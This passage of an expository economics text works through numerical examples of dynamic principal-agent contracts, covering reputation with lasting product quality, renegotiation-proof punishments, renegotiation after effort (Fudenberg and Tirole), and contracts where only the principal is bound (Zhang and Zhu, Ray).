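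That interest can be strong. Suppose half of a product's quality comes from current effort and half from a stock of past effort, which loses a fifth of its value every year. Effort e costs e²/2 a year, and the firm discounts at 5%. One more unit of effort raises later prices, which is worth 0.5/(0.05 + 0.20) = 2 to the firm, so it chooses an effort of 2. By Bohren's approximation for high quality, the firm then earns 3 a year. Of this, 2 comes from later prices, net of the cost of effort, and 1 comes from customers who expect the effort and pay for it now.

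If the firm could commit to its effort, it would choose 2.5 and earn 3.125. If effort had no lasting effect, the firm would earn nothing without commitment and 0.5 with it. Lasting quality therefore removes most of the loss from being unable to commit.

In this game, unlike in a contract between an employer and an employee, the firm does the hidden work that an agent would do, and nobody writes it a pay schedule. An employer and an employee are also both large players who can shift gains between themselves, whereas the firm's customers are small and anonymous. In Sannikov's model, which has the same kind of noise, the agent works because promised utility rises and falls with output. Bohren's result is a good reason to use Markov equilibria for a seller with anonymous customers, but it is weak evidence of how much an employer can achieve through her reputation.

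### Punishments that both sides would cancel

A promise or threat is also not credible if both sides would rather drop the punishment than carry it out. Suppose the job repeats every month forever, a success is worth 100, and both sides discount by a factor of 0.95 a month. With full commitment, the employer offers a bonus of 21 each month until a failure, after which she never offers incentives again.

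A success then gives the employee the 21 and a future worth 0.95 × 20 = 19, a total of 40, which is just enough to make him work. After the cost of effort he is left with 20, his entire rent from the job. The employer earns 1,580 in present value, compared with 1,200 under spot contracts.

After a failure, however, carrying out her threat would leave her with 1,000 and him with nothing. If they restarted the contract, she would get 1,580 and he would get 20, so both would prefer to restart it. But then he can expect 20 after a failure, and a bonus of 21 is too small to make him work. To motivate him again, she has to let him expect 20 + 0.95 × 20 = 39 from the contract. If they would also restart this more generous contract after a failure, 39 is no longer enough, and the amount has to rise to about 57. It keeps rising until it reaches 400, the value of a rent of 20 every month, which is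 what he gets from spot contracts.

The slope of the principal's value function v(w) determines which punishments survive renegotiation. Where v is rising, a larger promise makes both sides better off, so they will agree to cancel any punishment there. Where v is falling, the principal can gain only if the agent loses, so one of them will always refuse to renegotiate. A renegotiation-proof contract therefore uses only promises on the falling part. Excluding the other promises changes v, because the agent can no longer be punished as severely, so one has to find the falling part again and repeat the exclusion until v stops changing.

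A contract that spreads a risk-averse agent's rewards and punishments over time can survive renegotiation. In the earlier example, a failure permanently lowered the agent's pay from 100 to about 98. The principal gains from the lower pay, so she has no reason to restore it. Renegotiation is therefore much less of a danger to this kind of contract than to one in which the principal threatens to stop the work.

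The punishment of a principal who breaks her word can also fail, because both sides may prefer to call it off. In the yearly job with a success worth 70, going back to the Markov offers costs the employer 10 a year and the employee 20, so both would rather resume their earlier arrangement. A fine paid to the employee solves this problem. If δ is 0.8, the employer would pay up to 10/(1 − 0.8) = 50 to restore his trust, and he has no reason to waive the fine.

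Kostadinov shows how renegotiation can provide incentives. In this model, the principal can see the agent's effort but cannot prove it in court. Each period, the two sign a two-period contract with extremely risky pay in the second period. Before that second period starts, they replace the contract with a new two-period contract on the same terms. The risky terms never take effect, but they determine what the agent would get if he refused the new offer.

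For example, suppose the agent's utility is the logarithm of his pay, and the risky terms give him 1 or 10,000 with equal chance. Refusing to renegotiate would then be worth as much to him as a certain 100. If he also expected the principal to add a voluntary bonus of 9 to the low payment, refusing would be worth a certain 316. Both expect no bonus after he has shirked, so he has to accept a poor offer, but they expect the bonus after she has misbehaved, so she has to offer him more.

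Kostadinov proves that such contracts can achieve an efficient outcome however impatient the players are, provided the contract can specify large enough salaries. One-period contracts cannot do this when the players are impatient and the efficient outcome requires costly effort. Efficiency also generally cannot be achieved if the principal can close the firm, because she then cannot do worse than her outside option. The existing contract is part of the payoff-relevant state, but the equilibria are not Markov, since the same contract leads to different outcomes depending on who misbehaved. The result relies on visible effort and on courts that would enforce absurdly risky pay, so it is best read as showing what renegotiation can do in principle.

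### Renegotiation after the work is done

If the principal and agent can renegotiate after he chooses his effort but before the result is known, she can at best get him to randomise his effort. If she were sure he had worked, she would insure him against a bad result, and expecting this, he would have no reason to work. *Moral Hazard and Renegotiation in Agency Contracts* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1990) shows that the best contract under such renegotiation lets him choose between safe and risky pay.

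Suppose, for example, that working lowers the utility of the agent with utility 2√c by 2 and raises his chance of success from a quarter to a half. The risky option pays 144 for a success and 64 for a failure, and the safe option pays 81. He chooses the risky option if he has worked and the safe one if he has shirked, and he is equally well off whether he works or shirks.

Once the agent has chosen his effort, the employer could offer a less risky version of the first option, with a gap of 7 units of utility between success and failure instead of 8. If he worked, this saves her 0.94 on average. But if he shirked, he would now prefer the risky option to the safe payment of 81, so she would have to raise that payment to 83.27, which costs her 2.27. The new offer is worth making only if he probably worked. If she can reduce the gap by any amount, she leaves the contract alone as long as the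 probability that he worked is at most 9/13, about 69%. The contract therefore can't get him to work with a probability higher than 9/13.

The principal can raise the limit to about 70% by paying the agent enough to give him one extra unit of utility whatever he does, because raising a shirker's pay further then costs her more. In an earlier version of the paper, Fudenberg and Tirole (1988) find that leaving the agent such a rent can be worthwhile if his relative risk aversion is constant and below one, as it is here, and good results are valuable enough. In the example, a success would have to be worth over 3,300. With exponential or logarithmic utility, the principal leaves him no rent, and renegotiation changes only which mixtures of effort she can get.

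Fudenberg and Tirole suggest that this could explain why executives often have some choice over how risky their pay is, and why their pay may ignore results that arrive after they retire. They report that in 1980, 83 of the 100 largest American corporations had stock option plans, which let an executive decide when to cash in, while only 14 had restricted stock plans. But they describe the fit with their theory as a casual impression and do not test it against other explanations.

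The result also depends on who proposes the new terms. According to Wickelgren (2003, *Moral Hazard and Renegotiation*), Ma and Matthews found that the contract that is best without renegotiation survives renegotiation if the agent proposes them. If the agent asks for safer pay, the principal can refuse, suspecting that he has shirked.

### When only the principal is bound

Employment law often holds an employer to a contract but lets the employee leave. One response is a *self-enforcing contract*, which keeps the agent's promised utility at or above his market value at every date, so that he never wants to quit. The long-term insurance contracts in Karaivanov and Martin are self-enforcing. In *A Dynamic Principal-Agent Problem with One-Sided Commitment*, Zhang and Zhu (2024) find that such contracts are usually not the best a principal can do if the agent loses something by quitting and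 she can hire a replacement.

In the four-month job, binding the agent lowered the cost of risk from 2.5 to 1. A loss of 4 units of utility from quitting would have the same effect. After a failure in January, the full-commitment contract gives him 57 units over the last three months. He would stay, because the 60 he could get elsewhere would be worth only 56 after the loss from quitting. If he could quit without loss, a self-enforcing contract would have to give him 60.

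In Zhang and Zhu's model, the agent quits when his promised utility falls to his market value minus the cost of quitting. The principal must then offer a new agent the full market value, so if all agents are alike, she would rather have kept the old one. She accepts the risk of losing him because a self-enforcing contract, under which he would never quit, would cost her more. With identical agents, she earns most if the agent is bound to stay, less if he may quit, and least if she offers only self-enforcing contracts. They note that an agent might demand more in return for binding himself, which would change the comparison.

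If agents differ, the principal may prefer an agent who is free to quit. Incentives aside, suppose the current agent's market wage is 100 a month, but from February an equally good agent will be available for 64. If the current agent is bound for four months, he costs her 400. If he can quit but loses 2 units by doing so, she can offer him 121 in January and nothing afterwards. He quits in February and is as well off as with four months at 100. The replacement costs 192, so she pays 313 in total. This advantage exists only if the parties cannot renegotiate, since otherwise a bound agent could agree to leave on the same terms.

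The principal's plan is also time-inconsistent. Zhang and Zhu (2022), the preprint of the same paper, trace this mainly to the agent's changing market value. A contract has to match what he could get elsewhere when he signs it, so one signed in January generally differs from one signed in March, even if effort is visible and nothing is random. In their model, the principal is content with her plan whenever an agent quits, because she can then write a new contract with someone else. While an agent stays, she may wish she had promised him something different, but she has to keep to the contract.

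The agent's freedom to leave also affects when he gets his rewards. In *The Time Structure of Self-Enforcing Agreements*, Ray studies a principal who can commit to the current agreement and an agent who can break it. In every efficient sequence of agreements, there comes a point after which the remaining agreements give the agent as much as any efficient, self-enforcing sequence could. A late reward gives him a reason to keep all the agreements before it, whereas an early one gives him no reason to stay once he has received it.
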